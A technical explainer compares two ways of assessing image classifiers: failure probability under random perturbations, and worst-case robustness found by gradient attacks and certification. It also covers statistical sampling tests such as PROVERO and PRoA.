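# Failure probability of vision models under random perturbations, compared with worst-case search

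## Two questions about the same set of perturbations

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". Current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. Developers usually judge them by accuracy, the share of new test images they label correctly, but accuracy doesn't measure how a classifier responds when an image changes slightly. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives a toy example in which each image shows one vertical or one horizontal line, and the images with vertical lines are slightly brighter. A classifier that only adds up the pixel values labels every image correctly, but a change in brightness too small to notice is enough to change its answer. The closer the two classes are in brightness, the smaller the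 change needed.

Cameras often alter the images they capture. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, trace Gaussian noise to low light, defocus blur to a lens out of focus and motion blur to a fast-moving camera. Testers apply such changes, called perturbations, on purpose and look for errors. They can estimate how often a randomly drawn perturbation makes the model fail, or find out whether any perturbation within agreed limits does. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, lists two questions closely related to the second, worst-case one: how small a perturbation can cause a failure, and which allowed perturbation produces the largest error.

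These measurements matter most in products that can injure people. In these products, the perception component, which interprets camera images, needs a safety argument, a structured chain of claims and evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. It needs one because the rest of the system acts on its output and because developers use machine learning for vision where they cannot write a clear specification to check the component against, as Hu, Salay and colleagues explain in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022).

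### Perturbations, failures and the margin score

The perturbation set contains all the changes to an image that a test allows. The perturbation distribution specifies how likely each change is. The failure set contains the perturbed images on which the model's output is wrong.

A classifier computes a numerical score for every label and returns the label with the highest one. The margin score, which Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use to define failure, is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score:

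s(x′) = max over wrong classes i of z_i(x′) − z_c(x′)

Here x′ is the perturbed image, z_i is the score for class i and c is the correct class. If the correct class is "stop sign" and scores 6.0, and the best wrong class scores 4.5, the margin score is 4.5 − 6.0 = −1.5 and the model's answer is right. A margin score of zero or more is a failure. The margin score also shows how close a correct answer came to being wrong, which a right-or-wrong record does not.

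The table applies these terms to an invented road-sign classifier looking at one photograph of a stop sign.

| | Rotation | Gaussian noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation set | Every angle from −30° to 30° | Every change of at most 8/255 to each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Every Gaussian blur with a width of 0 to 4 pixels |
| Perturbation distribution | All angles equally likely | An independent Gaussian draw for each pixel, repeated if it exceeds the limit | Narrow blurs likelier than wide ones |
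| Failure set | The sign turned by 27.6° or more | The sign under certain noise patterns, too many to list | The sign under blurs wider than 3.1 pixels |
| Margin score of one draw | −4.2 at 10° | −1.5 | +0.3 at 3.4 pixels |

The rotation limit is the one used in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017), which also shifted the images by up to about 10% of their size. A rotation by θ moves the pixel at (u, v), measured from the centre, to (u cos θ − v sin θ, u sin θ + v cos θ), and interpolation fills in values that fall between pixels. One number, θ, therefore describes the whole perturbation, whereas noise on a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels takes 3,072 numbers.

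The noise column also depends on the choice to cut off the Gaussian noise, which has no upper limit. Without a cut-off, the perturbation set would contain every possible image, including a clean photograph of a different sign, and the worst-case question would be trivial.

Papers differ on what counts as the correct class. Webb and colleagues use the label that the model gives to the unperturbed image, while others use the true label. Hu and colleagues use both, as separate requirements. Using the model's own label avoids having to label the test images, but a model that misclassifies a sign in the same way under every perturbation then gets a perfect result, whereas it would fail under every perturbation if compared with the true label.

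### Failure probability and worst-case robustness

Write Δ for the perturbation set, P for the perturbation distribution and s(x, δ) for the margin score of image x after perturbation δ. The failure probability of the image is

p(x) = ∫ 1[s(x, δ) ≥ 0] dP(δ), taken over Δ

The bracket equals 1 when the model fails and 0 otherwise, so the integral is the total probability of the failing perturbations. It is also the long-run share of failures if one keeps drawing perturbations at random. The model is worst-case robust on the image if s(x, δ) < 0 for every δ in Δ, that is, if the failure set is empty.

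If a model is worst-case robust, no perturbation in the set causes a failure, so its failure probability is zero under any distribution over the set.

The converse does not hold, because failures can exist and have probability zero. Suppose the perturbation set contains every angle from −30° to 30°, the distribution puts all its weight on whole degrees, and the model misreads the sign only between 12.2° and 12.8°. The failure probability is zero, but the model is not worst-case robust. Webb and colleagues note in their discussion section that counterexamples may lie on a set of measure zero, which corrects an earlier passage equating a zero integral with a formally verified network. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) expresses the same distinction through the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The worst case is the supremum of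 the loss, the smallest number that the loss does not exceed under any perturbation. The essential supremum is the smallest number that the loss exceeds only with probability zero, and it can be lower.

For most networks, a failure can exist but have zero probability only when scores tie exactly or the distribution skips part of the perturbation set. The scores vary continuously with the pixel values, so if the margin score is above zero at one angle, the network also misreads the image at all angles close by. A distribution that covers the whole range gives those angles some probability, however small. A tester is much more likely to encounter a failure probability that is positive but too small to notice.

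The model misreads the stop sign at three of the 61 whole-degree angles from −30° to 30° (28°, 29° and 30°). If all 61 angles are equally likely, the failure probability is 3/61, or 4.9%. The image still fails the worst-case test, as it would if the model misread it at only one angle or at sixty.

The 4.9% figure depends on that set of angles and the distribution over them. If the set also includes all the angles between the 61 grid points, the misreadings begin at 27.6° and cover 2.4 of the 60 degrees, which gives 4.0%. If upright signs are more likely than tilted ones, with weights falling evenly from 31 at 0° to 1 at either end of the grid, the three misread angles have 6/961 of the total weight, or 0.6%. The right weights depend on how signs tilt on real roads, but the worst-case result is the same for all of them.

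Robey and colleagues also define a criterion between the two extremes, under which an input passes if a random perturbation causes failure with probability at most ρ. On the uniform 61-angle test, the stop sign just passes at ρ = 5% and fails at ρ = 1%.

### From one image to a test set

To describe a whole model, testers combine the results for thousands of single images in at least three ways. They can average the failure probabilities. They can count the share of images whose failure probability is at or below a threshold ρ, which Robey and colleagues call ProbAcc(ρ). Or they can report worst-case accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation in the set. A simpler measure related to the average is random accuracy, the share of images classified correctly after one random perturbation each. Its expected value is one minus the mean failure probability.

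Two models with the same average failure rate can differ greatly in how their failures are distributed across images. Suppose model A fails on 0.1% of perturbations for every image, while model B fails on every perturbation for 0.1% of the images and never fails on the rest.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean failure probability | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Images with failure probability of at most 1% | 100% | 99.9% |
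| Images with failure probability of at most 0.01% | 0% | 99.9% |
| Worst-case accuracy | 0% | 99.9% |

Someone who can choose the perturbation could defeat model A on every image and model B on one in a thousand. Under random perturbations, however, model A can be more reliable. If a camera photographs the same sign three times with independent noise in each frame, and the system takes a majority vote, model A is wrong about three times in a million. Model B is still wrong on one sign in a thousand, because it fails on every frame of that sign. Model A's advantage depends on the perturbations being independent, so it disappears if a badly focused lens blurs all three frames alike.

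Real models can look more like A than B. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports all three figures for ResNet-18, a standard network, trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes. Under uniform noise of at most 0.03 per pixel value, the mean probability of a correct answer was 97.64%. The failure probability was at most 10% for 95.04% of images and at most 1% for 89.82%. Under the strongest attacks, which search for a perturbation that causes an error, accuracy was 0.0%.

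Those percentages have different denominators. Zhang and colleagues compute the averages and threshold shares only over images that the model classifies correctly before any perturbation, but they compute the accuracy under attack over all test images. The model classified 94.85% of the unperturbed images correctly. Counting the rest as failures under every perturbation would lower the mean from 97.64% to about 92.6% and the 1% threshold figure from 89.82% to about 85.2%. The gap to zero would still be very large, but the choice of denominator could matter much more with a more robust model.

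The order of the minimum and the average also matters. Hendrycks and Dietterich define worst-case robustness as the minimum, over perturbations, of accuracy on the whole data distribution. Read literally, their formula applies the same perturbation to every image. Worst-case accuracy as defined above allows a different perturbation for each image, so it can't be higher.

A similar effect appears when testers pool several kinds of perturbation. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about images. Text overlays, the most disruptive single kind, changed the answer for about 23.9% of images. Across all kinds, about 37.6% of images had at least one changed answer. Adding perturbations can never reduce the number of images with at least one changed answer, but it can raise or lower the average rate of change over perturbations.

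### When the perturbation changes the right answer

All these quantities rest on the assumption that the perturbation leaves the true label unchanged. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) states this formally using a labelling oracle, in practice a group of people, that gives every image either its true class or a "garbage" mark if nobody can label it. The assumption holds if no allowed perturbation changes the oracle's answer. Small limits on pixel changes are meant to ensure this, but Engstrom and colleagues say visual similarity is extraordinarily difficult to define rigorously, since the definition would have to capture human perception.

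The assumption fails, for example, under heavy blur. In *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, Dodge and Karam (2017) asked 15 people to sort photographs of dogs into ten breeds under increasing blur and noise. People were more accurate than the networks on distorted images, but their accuracy fell faster with blur than with noise. Past some blur width, the photograph no longer shows the dog's breed. Test designers sometimes exclude the most severe perturbations for this reason. *SwordBench* (2026), for example, omits the heaviest of the five severity levels in ImageNet-C, the corruption benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich, because the damage often obscures the object.

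How much blur is too much depends on the task. Hu and colleagues showed people images for a fifth of a second and asked only whether each contained a car. They measured visual change on a scale where 0 means no visible loss and values near 1 mean severe degradation. Accuracy held until visual change reached 0.98 for defocus blur and 0.91 for Gaussian noise, but only 0.48 for random colour changes. People can evidently still recognise a car when the blur is too strong for them to make fine distinctions.

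Without a human baseline of this kind, a low score is hard to interpret. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) tested a ResNet-18 that correctly labelled 90.68% of unperturbed images of colorectal tissue. The average probability of a correct label was about 66% under defocus blur and 40% under motion blur. Some of that loss may come from weaknesses in the model, and some may occur because the blur removed tissue detail that any reader would need. The experiment had no human readers, so it can't separate the two.

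When a perturbation doesn't preserve the label as assumed, it can distort the worst-case result more than the failure probability. Suppose nobody can read the stop sign under blurs wider than 3.5 pixels, and these blurs have a total probability of 2%. The failure probability is then off by at most two percentage points, but the unreadable images may be the only ones on which the worst-case search finds a failure.

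The error can also make a model look better than it is. Tramèr and colleagues examined a classifier of handwritten digits that had certificates for 87% of the test images. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation in the set makes the model fail on a given image. Here the set allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is enough to turn some digits into others. The researchers altered images within this limit to change which digit people saw. The model agreed with the human labels on 60% of the images altered by an automated method and on 12% of those altered by hand. The proofs were valid, but for those images they guaranteed that the model would keep the original label even though the digit had changed.

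## Searching for the worst perturbation

A model is worst-case robust on an image if the highest margin score that any perturbation in the set can produce is below zero. Attacks estimate this maximum by trying perturbations and keeping the worst one, which gives a lower bound. Certificates instead calculate an upper bound on it.

### Gradient attacks on pixel values

For pixel changes, testers mostly use projected gradient descent (PGD), which in this use climbs the loss despite its name. The tester supplies the image x₀, its correct label c, the network's weights, a limit ε on the change to each pixel value, a step size α and a number of steps. The search starts at a random point within the limit. At each step it computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the rate at which the loss rises or falls as each pixel value increases, and applies the update

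x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ loss(x_t, c)) )

The sign function moves every pixel value by α in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection Π then moves any value more than ε from its original, or outside the range 0 to 1, back to the nearest allowed value.

Many small pixel changes can add up to a large change in the margin score. Suppose a 32-by-32 colour photograph of the stop sign has a margin score of −1.5, and the score rises or falls by an average of 0.02 per unit change in a pixel value. Moving each of the 3,072 values by 8/255 in whichever direction raises the score adds 3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255, or about 1.9, bringing it to +0.4. This calculation assumes that the score is a linear function of the pixels. In a real network, the direction that raises the score can change as the pixels change, so the search takes small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one.

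Every step takes one forward pass through the network, which computes the scores, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. Restarting from new random points multiplies the computation. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems whose designers first removed the images for which PGD found a perturbation that caused an error. The designers allowed PGD 100 steps for each of 1,000 restarts, which is up to 100,000 gradient computations per image.

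PGD can stop at a local peak of the loss that is lower than the true maximum. It can also fail because the gradient gives no useful direction. The usual loss is log(1 + Σ exp(z_i − z_c)), summed over the wrong classes i. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 100 leaves its answers and its failure set the same, but changes a margin score of −1.5 to −150. The exponential is then about 10⁻⁶⁵, which is too small for 32-bit arithmetic, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The search never moves, and the network looks robust. Climbing the margin score instead of the loss avoids this problem.

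### What a failed attack establishes

Anyone can confirm a successful attack by running the perturbed image through the model, but a failed attack shows only that the model correctly classified every perturbed image the search tried. Accuracy under attack therefore counts images with undiscovered failures as correct, so it is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. If an attack finds failures for 400 of 1,000 images, worst-case accuracy is at most 60% and could be zero.

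Stronger attacks have often lowered such figures. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine published defences, methods meant to make networks robust. Seven relied on gradients that pointed the attack in the wrong direction or gave it no direction, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one in part. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) note in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that networks trained on attacked images still often do worse under stronger attacks or attacks adapted to the defence.

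Researchers now commonly report accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks. An image counts as broken if any of them succeeds. Three use gradients. The fourth tries random changes, so a zero gradient doesn't stop it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) gives AutoAttack's settings as 100 iterations and five restarts. A fixed suite makes results comparable between papers, but it can miss failures.

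SoundnessBench, a problem set in the 2026 competition, includes failures deliberately planted where PGD struggles to find them. It is meant to test verifiers, the programs that try to produce certificates, because on ordinary problems nobody can tell whether a claimed proof is correct if no program finds a failure.

A reported success can depend on rounding. Under the 2026 rules, a perturbed image had to lie exactly within the perturbation set, and the organisers recomputed the network's output in one fixed software version. If the output missed the condition for failure by no more than 0.0001, the program still earned its points, but the organisers didn't count the result as refuting another program's proof.

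### Grids and random draws

*Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (Barbany Mayor, 2020), following Engstrom and colleagues, explains that gradient attacks work poorly on angles and shifts because the loss has many separate peaks as these parameters vary. Since there are only a few parameters, a tester can instead try every value on a grid.

Grid search needs a range and a spacing for each parameter, along with the model's scores but not its gradients. The tester applies every combination in turn and keeps the worst. In Barbany Mayor's version, a perturbation that causes a wrong answer ranks above one that doesn't, and higher loss breaks ties. The order matters because the perturbation with the highest loss doesn't always change the label. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019)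 shows a photograph that a standard network classified correctly at most angles on the grid but labelled "airplane" at one of them.

Grid search takes one forward pass per combination of parameter values. Combining 61 angles with seven horizontal and seven vertical shifts takes 2,989 passes per image, while testing blur widths from 0 to 4 pixels in steps of 0.1 takes only 41. Barbany Mayor's full set has six parameters (two shifts, a rotation, a shear and two scales), so trying ten values of each would take a million passes. For pixel changes, trying just two options for each of an image's 3,072 pixel values would require 2^3072 passes.

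A grid search can miss failures between its points. If the perturbation set is finite, such as the 61 whole-degree angles, the search can test every perturbation and give the exact answer. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) identified twelve kinds of image transformation, including several blurs, that a program can check completely in time polynomial in the size of the image.

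Worst-of-k replaces the grid with k independent random draws and keeps the worst by the same rule. This takes k forward passes, however many perturbation parameters there are. If the failure probability is p, the chance that at least one draw fails is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For the stop sign with all angles from −30° to 30° equally likely, p is 4.0%, so ten draws find a failure about 34% of the time and 100 draws about 98%. If p were one in a million, 100 draws would find a failure about 0.01% of the time, so worst-of-k is likely to miss failures that random perturbations rarely cause.

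Barbany Mayor also tried a search that draws each new transformation near the worst one so far. If the new one is at least as bad, the search moves there and multiplies the spread of its draws by 1.5. Otherwise it divides the spread by the fourth root of 1.5, so four failures cancel one success. Because the spread can shrink until the search is stuck at a local peak, the program resets the spread once it has shrunk as much as it would after five straight failures.

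### Bounding the scores

A verifier produces a certificate for pixel changes by calculating a range for every value inside the network. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, starts with the interval from x₀ − ε to x₀ + ε for each pixel value. To find the upper end of a weighted sum, it takes the upper end of each input with a positive weight and the lower end of each input with a negative weight, and does the reverse for the lower end. Many networks then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so an interval from −1 to 2 becomes 0 to 2. The last layer gives an interval for every score. If the "stop sign" score is at least 5.1 and no other score can exceed 4.9, the margin score is at most −0.2 throughout the set, which proves that the set contains no failures.

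These intervals can be much too wide. Suppose two units in a network both equal x, which lies between −1 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives −2 to 2 because it treats the units as independent. Such errors build up from layer to layer, and the final bound can be above zero even when no failure exists.

More precise verifiers bound each unit by linear functions of the pixels, so that the two copies of x cancel. If the interval entering a ReLU includes zero, they can also treat positive and negative inputs as separate cases and get tighter bounds in each. This strategy, called branch and bound, can in principle settle every image, but 20 such splits can produce about a million cases. Melis and colleagues point out that the exact problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every instance in time polynomial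 in its size. Verifiers therefore run with a time limit and return a proof, a failure or no answer.

Certified accuracy, the share of test images proven to be classified correctly under every allowed perturbation, is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. An attack that succeeded on a certified image would expose a mistake in the proof or the program. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports that accuracy under AutoAttack was higher than certified accuracy at every perturbation size. Such checks are useful because verifiers have bugs. Eight of the 13 programs in the 2026 competition gave at least one incorrect answer or claimed to have found a failure without supplying a valid one. The winner, α,β-CROWN, did so once. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to require the programs to supply proofs.

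### Turning a grid into a proof

A whole-degree grid doesn't show what happens at 12.5°, but a limit on how fast the margin score changes can. Suppose the score changes by at most L per degree. This rate is called a Lipschitz constant. If neighbouring grid angles are h degrees apart, every angle in the range is within h/2 of one of them, so

s(θ) ≤ (highest margin score on the grid) + L · h/2

If the highest score on the grid is −m, the right-hand side is below zero whenever h < 2m/L.

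Suppose the invented stop sign is rotated between −20° and 20°, its highest margin score at the 41 whole-degree angles is −0.9, at 20°, and L is 1.2 per degree. The spacing has to be less than 2 × 0.9/1.2 = 1.5°, so one degree is fine enough. Every angle in the range is within 0.5° of a tested angle, so its margin score is at most −0.9 + 1.2 × 0.5 = −0.3. The 41 forward passes are therefore enough to prove that the model reads the sign correctly at every angle in the range.

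The proof takes more computation near a failure. The misreadings begin at 27.6°. If the range extends to 27° on both sides and the highest score, at 27°, is −0.06, the spacing has to be less than 0.1°, which takes at least 542 evenly spaced angles. Most of these angles are unnecessary because the scores are lower far from 27°. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) uses a procedure that splits an interval only where its bound is still too high. The bound is the average of the scores at the interval's two ends plus L · h/2. If the stop sign scores −1.3 at 19° and −0.9 at 20°, the bound between them is −0.5, which is tighter than the −0.3 obtained from the higher score alone.

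L has to be a proven limit, because an estimate from the grid can miss a steep change between grid points. A model that misreads the sign only between 12.2° and 12.8° can have ordinary scores at 12° and 13°. Its score would have to rise from −3.6 at 12° to zero at 12.2°, a rate of 18 per degree, which a proven L of 1.2 rules out. With a proven L, an unsuccessful trial with a score of −m also rules out failures within m/L of the tested angle. The score of −4.2 at 10° rules them out for 3.5° on either side.

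For a deep network, a provable L for the margin score is usually far too large to be useful. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) instead bound how fast each pixel value changes as the image rotates. They split the range of angles into short intervals, sample each pixel's value at a few angles in each interval, and draw one straight line below the samples and another above. They then use the pixel's Lipschitz constant to move the lines far enough apart to bound its value at the angles between the samples. A verifier passes these lines through the network as it would bounds on noise.

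To keep the error per pixel below ε, an interval must be split into L times its width, divided by 2ε, subdivisions. In one test on CIFAR-10, L was 22.2 per radian, or about 0.39 per degree, so a one-degree interval needs about 1,900 subdivisions for an error of 0.0001. Cohen and colleagues process the subdivisions in parallel on a graphics processor, which cut the time per image from about 2,390 seconds for an earlier method to 1.9 seconds in their fastest setting.

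The tests used the first 100 images of each dataset. On CIFAR-10, the network classified 74 correctly without rotation, and the method certified 65 of them for every angle from −10° to 10°. On TinyImageNet, which has 64-by-64 images in 200 classes, the network classified 59 correctly, and the method certified 18 of them for angles up to 5°. The other 41 may have failures, or the bounds may have been too loose to certify them. Narrower intervals can certify more images. On handwritten digits rotated by up to 30°, the method certified 86 images with six-degree intervals and 98, all that the network classified correctly, with one-degree intervals.

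Shifts have two parameters, so dividing the range of each into N parts gives N² cells, and each further parameter multiplies the number by N. Camera motion adds another difficulty. When a camera turns sideways, the formula for where each pixel moves contains a fraction, and its rate of change grows without bound as the denominator approaches zero. The method of Durand and colleagues must account for such points. They applied it to networks from the verification competition and found that some were systematically vulnerable to camera motion.

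The grid argument also works for blur width, because each blurred pixel is a weighted average whose weights change gradually with the width. More realistic blur can be harder to express in a form that verifiers accept. *veriFIRE* (2026), a case study of a wildfire detector, trained a second network to imitate the sensor manufacturer's blur formula and placed it in front of the detector. A proof then covers the imitated blur, and the paper describes the difference from the real formula as negligible compared with the sensor's noise.

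### How far apart attacks and certificates are

Training greatly affects the gap. Melis and colleagues first trained networks on images altered by PGD, then used each as a teacher for a second network of the same design. The second network's training also penalised loose interval bounds. The table gives their results for changes of up to ε per pixel value.

| Dataset and limit ε | Training | Unperturbed accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
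|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Attacked images | 88.67% | 72.41% | About 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | With interval bounds | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Attacked images | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | With interval bounds | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Attacked images | 46.78% | 33.16% | About 0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | With interval bounds | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

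At 8/255, the bounds on worst-case accuracy are less than one percentage point apart for the second network and about 42 points apart for its teacher. The zeros are estimates, because the researchers stopped after the verifier failed to prove any of the first ten images robust within 1,000 seconds each. They reflect how hard the teachers are to verify, and the teachers could well be more robust than their students. The students are easier to certify but less accurate on unperturbed images, by almost 20 points at 8/255.

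Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can rank networks differently. In a controlled comparison on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, an earlier training method called CC-DIST had higher accuracy under AutoAttack than the new method (69.97% against 68.38%) but lower certified accuracy (59.80% against 65.20%). CC-DIST's worst-case accuracy could be anywhere between 59.80% and 69.97%, so either network could be more robust.

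More computing time narrows the gap but may not close it. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained for certification, with 1,000 seconds of verification per image. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a seven-layer network had a certified accuracy of 66.04%, and 6.58% of images timed out. A wider version was more accurate on unperturbed images (85.37% against 83.54%), but its certified accuracy was 60.28%, and 14.33% of images timed out. If the verifier found failures on all the remaining images, the wider network's worst-case accuracy is between 60.28% and 74.61%.

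A network's design can also make certificates easier to obtain. SortNet, a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most one, had the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 (40.39%) in the comparison by Melis and colleagues.

The certified accuracies in both papers are for images of at most 64 by 64 pixels. The 2026 competition included VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters and takes 150,528 pixel values as input, but only in 18 problems, some of which allowed only one pixel to change. Its vision transformers, a type of network now common in image recognition, had two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, compared with about 86 million in the standard base version. The designers had shrunk them because transformers are difficult to verify.

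## Estimating failure probability by direct sampling

Simple Monte Carlo estimates an image's failure probability p by drawing N perturbations from the perturbation distribution and running the model on each. If the model fails on K of them, the estimate is p̂ = K/N. Each draw takes one forward pass, as in the worst-of-k search. For a given p and N, the accuracy doesn't depend on how many numbers describe a perturbation, so noise on 3,072 pixel values needs no more draws than a single rotation angle.

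### The cost of rare failures

Count each draw as 1 if the model fails and 0 if it doesn't. One draw then has variance p(1 − p), and the average of N independent draws has variance p(1 − p)/N. The standard error is the square root of that variance, and dividing it by p gives the relative standard error:

√(p(1 − p)/N) / p = √((1 − p)/(Np))

For the invented stop sign, with all angles from −30° to 30° equally likely, the failure probability p is 4.0%. A thousand draws give about 40 failures and a relative error of about 15%, and 2,400 draws reduce the error to 10%. If p is one in a million, a 10% error takes (1 − p)/(0.01p), or about 10⁸, draws. The expected number of failures in N draws is Np, so a 10% error requires about 100 failures, however rare they are.

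*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) reports about 0.003 seconds per draw for large networks trained on ImageNet, a benchmark of everyday photographs. At that speed, 10⁸ draws take about three and a half days for one image and 95 years for 10,000 images.

### When no draw fails

If none of the N draws fails, the estimate is zero, but p may still be positive. The chance of no failure in N independent draws is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is very close to −ln(0.05)/N, or about 3/N. After N draws without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that p is below 3/N. Showing that p is below one in a million takes about 3 million draws without a failure at 95% confidence, or 4.6 million at 99%.

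The 95% means that if p were one in a million or more, at most 5% of such tests would find no failures. This differs from the chance that a particular image with no observed failures has p below one in a million, which also depends on how common such images are. Suppose 900 of 1,000 images have a failure probability of exactly one in a million and the other 100 never fail. After 3 million draws on each image, about 45 of the 900 will show no failures, along with all of the 100. Almost a third of the images with no observed failures therefore don't have p below one in a million.

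A test with no failures doesn't prove that the model never fails. If the model misreads the sign only within an interval 0.000006° wide, which is one ten-millionth of the range from −30° to 30°, it passes the test about 74% of the time, although it isn't worst-case robust. The bound holds only for the distribution that the tester sampled.

### Exact intervals and simpler bounds

When some draws fail, the same reasoning gives an exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval. For 95% confidence, the upper limit is the p at which K or fewer failures would have a 2.5% chance, and the lower limit is the p at which K or more would. Forty failures in 1,000 draws give an interval from 2.9% to 5.4%.

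A common approximate interval is the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, but after zero failures the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has no width. *CORE-RL* (2026), which estimates how often a trained control policy fails under noise, uses exact intervals because the approximation is unreliable near zero. The exact interval's guarantee holds for any N and p if the trials are independent and have the same failure probability.

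In *Get Global Guarantees*, Mu and Lim (2025) also recommend exact tests. They point out that Robey and colleagues estimated each image's failure probability from 100 draws. Even if none of the 100 fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is 3%, so 100 draws are too few to show that an image meets a 1% threshold.

Mu and Lim's example against an approximate method is less convincing. In it, a model fails on 2 of 30 draws, and the limit on the failure probability p is 1%. The exact test gives no evidence that p is below the limit. The approximate interval starts at 1.5%, and Mu and Lim treat this as evidence that the model meets the limit, but an interval entirely above the limit is evidence that the model exceeds it. The exact test in the other direction supports the same conclusion, because two or more failures would have only a 3.6% chance if p were 1%.

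Researchers often use looser bounds that are easier to build into proofs. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error without any knowledge of p:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε²)

This formula requires about 2.6 million draws for an error of at most 0.1 percentage points with 99% confidence. It requires far more draws than necessary when failures are rare, because it allows for the much larger variance at p = 50%. Chernoff bounds take p into account. Baluta and colleagues use one in which the probability that the estimate is at least η too low is at most exp(−Nη²/(2p)). If no draw fails, the estimate is zero, so η equals p and the bound becomes exp(−Np/2). Showing that p is at most one in a million with 95% confidence then takes about 6 million draws without a failure. An exact calculation requires half as many, while the one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality requires 1.5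 trillion.

### Tests that stop early

Often the tester only needs to know whether p is below some limit, and the number of draws needed then depends on how close p is to that limit. Mu and Lim give a formula by which showing that p is below 1%, with error rates of 5%, takes about 3,100 draws if p is 0.5% and about 102,000 if it is 0.9%. Since p is unknown, it makes sense to keep drawing until the answer is clear. But a tester who stops the first time an ordinary 95% interval excludes the limit will be wrong more than 5% of the time, because each check gives the interval another chance to exclude the limit by luck.

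PROVERO, the program by Baluta and colleagues, avoids this by running a series of tests. It decides whether p is at most a limit θ or above θ + η, with at most a δ chance of error. Each test uses an interval on one side of the limit and makes enough draws to tell values of p below the interval from values above it. The first intervals are wide and take few draws. If a test shows that p is above an interval that lies above the limit, the program stops and answers "no". If p is below an interval that lies below the limit, it answers "yes". Otherwise it halves the intervals, moving closer to the limit. It divides δ among all the tests it might run, so the total chance of error stays within δ.

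With θ = 10%, η = 0.1%, δ = 1% and a true p of 30%, PROVERO stops after 4,246 draws. Baluta and colleagues compare their program with estimating p directly, which takes over 55 million draws by their Chernoff formula. This somewhat overstates PROVERO's advantage, since Hoeffding's inequality gives the same precision with about 10.6 million draws.

The PROVERO paper tested 38 networks under random pixel noise. For handwritten digits, with θ = 0.01% and η = 0.1%, PROVERO made 80,424 draws per image on average, although by the paper's formula the final test alone would have taken about 19,000. Early tests save few draws when p is low and η is larger than θ, because no interval below θ is wide enough to use. For three of the ImageNet networks, with θ and η both at 0.1%, the averages ranged from about 645,000 to 745,000 draws per image.

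PROVERO reached an answer in more than 95% of the digit cases and 98% of the ImageNet cases, while the verifier ERAN timed out on every ImageNet network. But a "yes" from PROVERO is much weaker than a certificate, because it supports only the claim that the failure probability is at most θ + η, which is 0.11% for the digits and 0.2% for ImageNet.

Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022), in *PRoA*, apply early stopping to rotations, shifts, blur and colour changes. Their program, also called PRoA, uses a version of Hoeffding's inequality with an error margin that holds at every number of draws n at once:

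ε(n) = √( [0.6 ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + ln(24/δ)/1.8] / n )

The method keeps drawing samples until the whole range p̂ ± ε(n) lies on one side of a 5% limit, or until it reaches a maximum, which was 10,000 draws in one of the CIFAR-10 tests. Being able to stop at any time increases the number of draws needed. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, showing that an image's failure probability is below 5% takes about 6,900 draws, even if none of them fails. A tester who fixed the number in advance and used the exact binomial bound would need about 450.

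PRoA also counts some correct answers as failures. It converts the scores into class probabilities and takes d as half the gap between the two highest probabilities for the unperturbed image. It counts a perturbation as a failure if any class probability changes by d or more, because smaller changes can't change the label. Suppose the top two probabilities are 0.80 and 0.10, so d is 0.35. A perturbation that lowers the first to 0.44 and raises the second to 0.20 leaves the label the same, but PRoA counts it as a failure because the first probability fell by 0.36.

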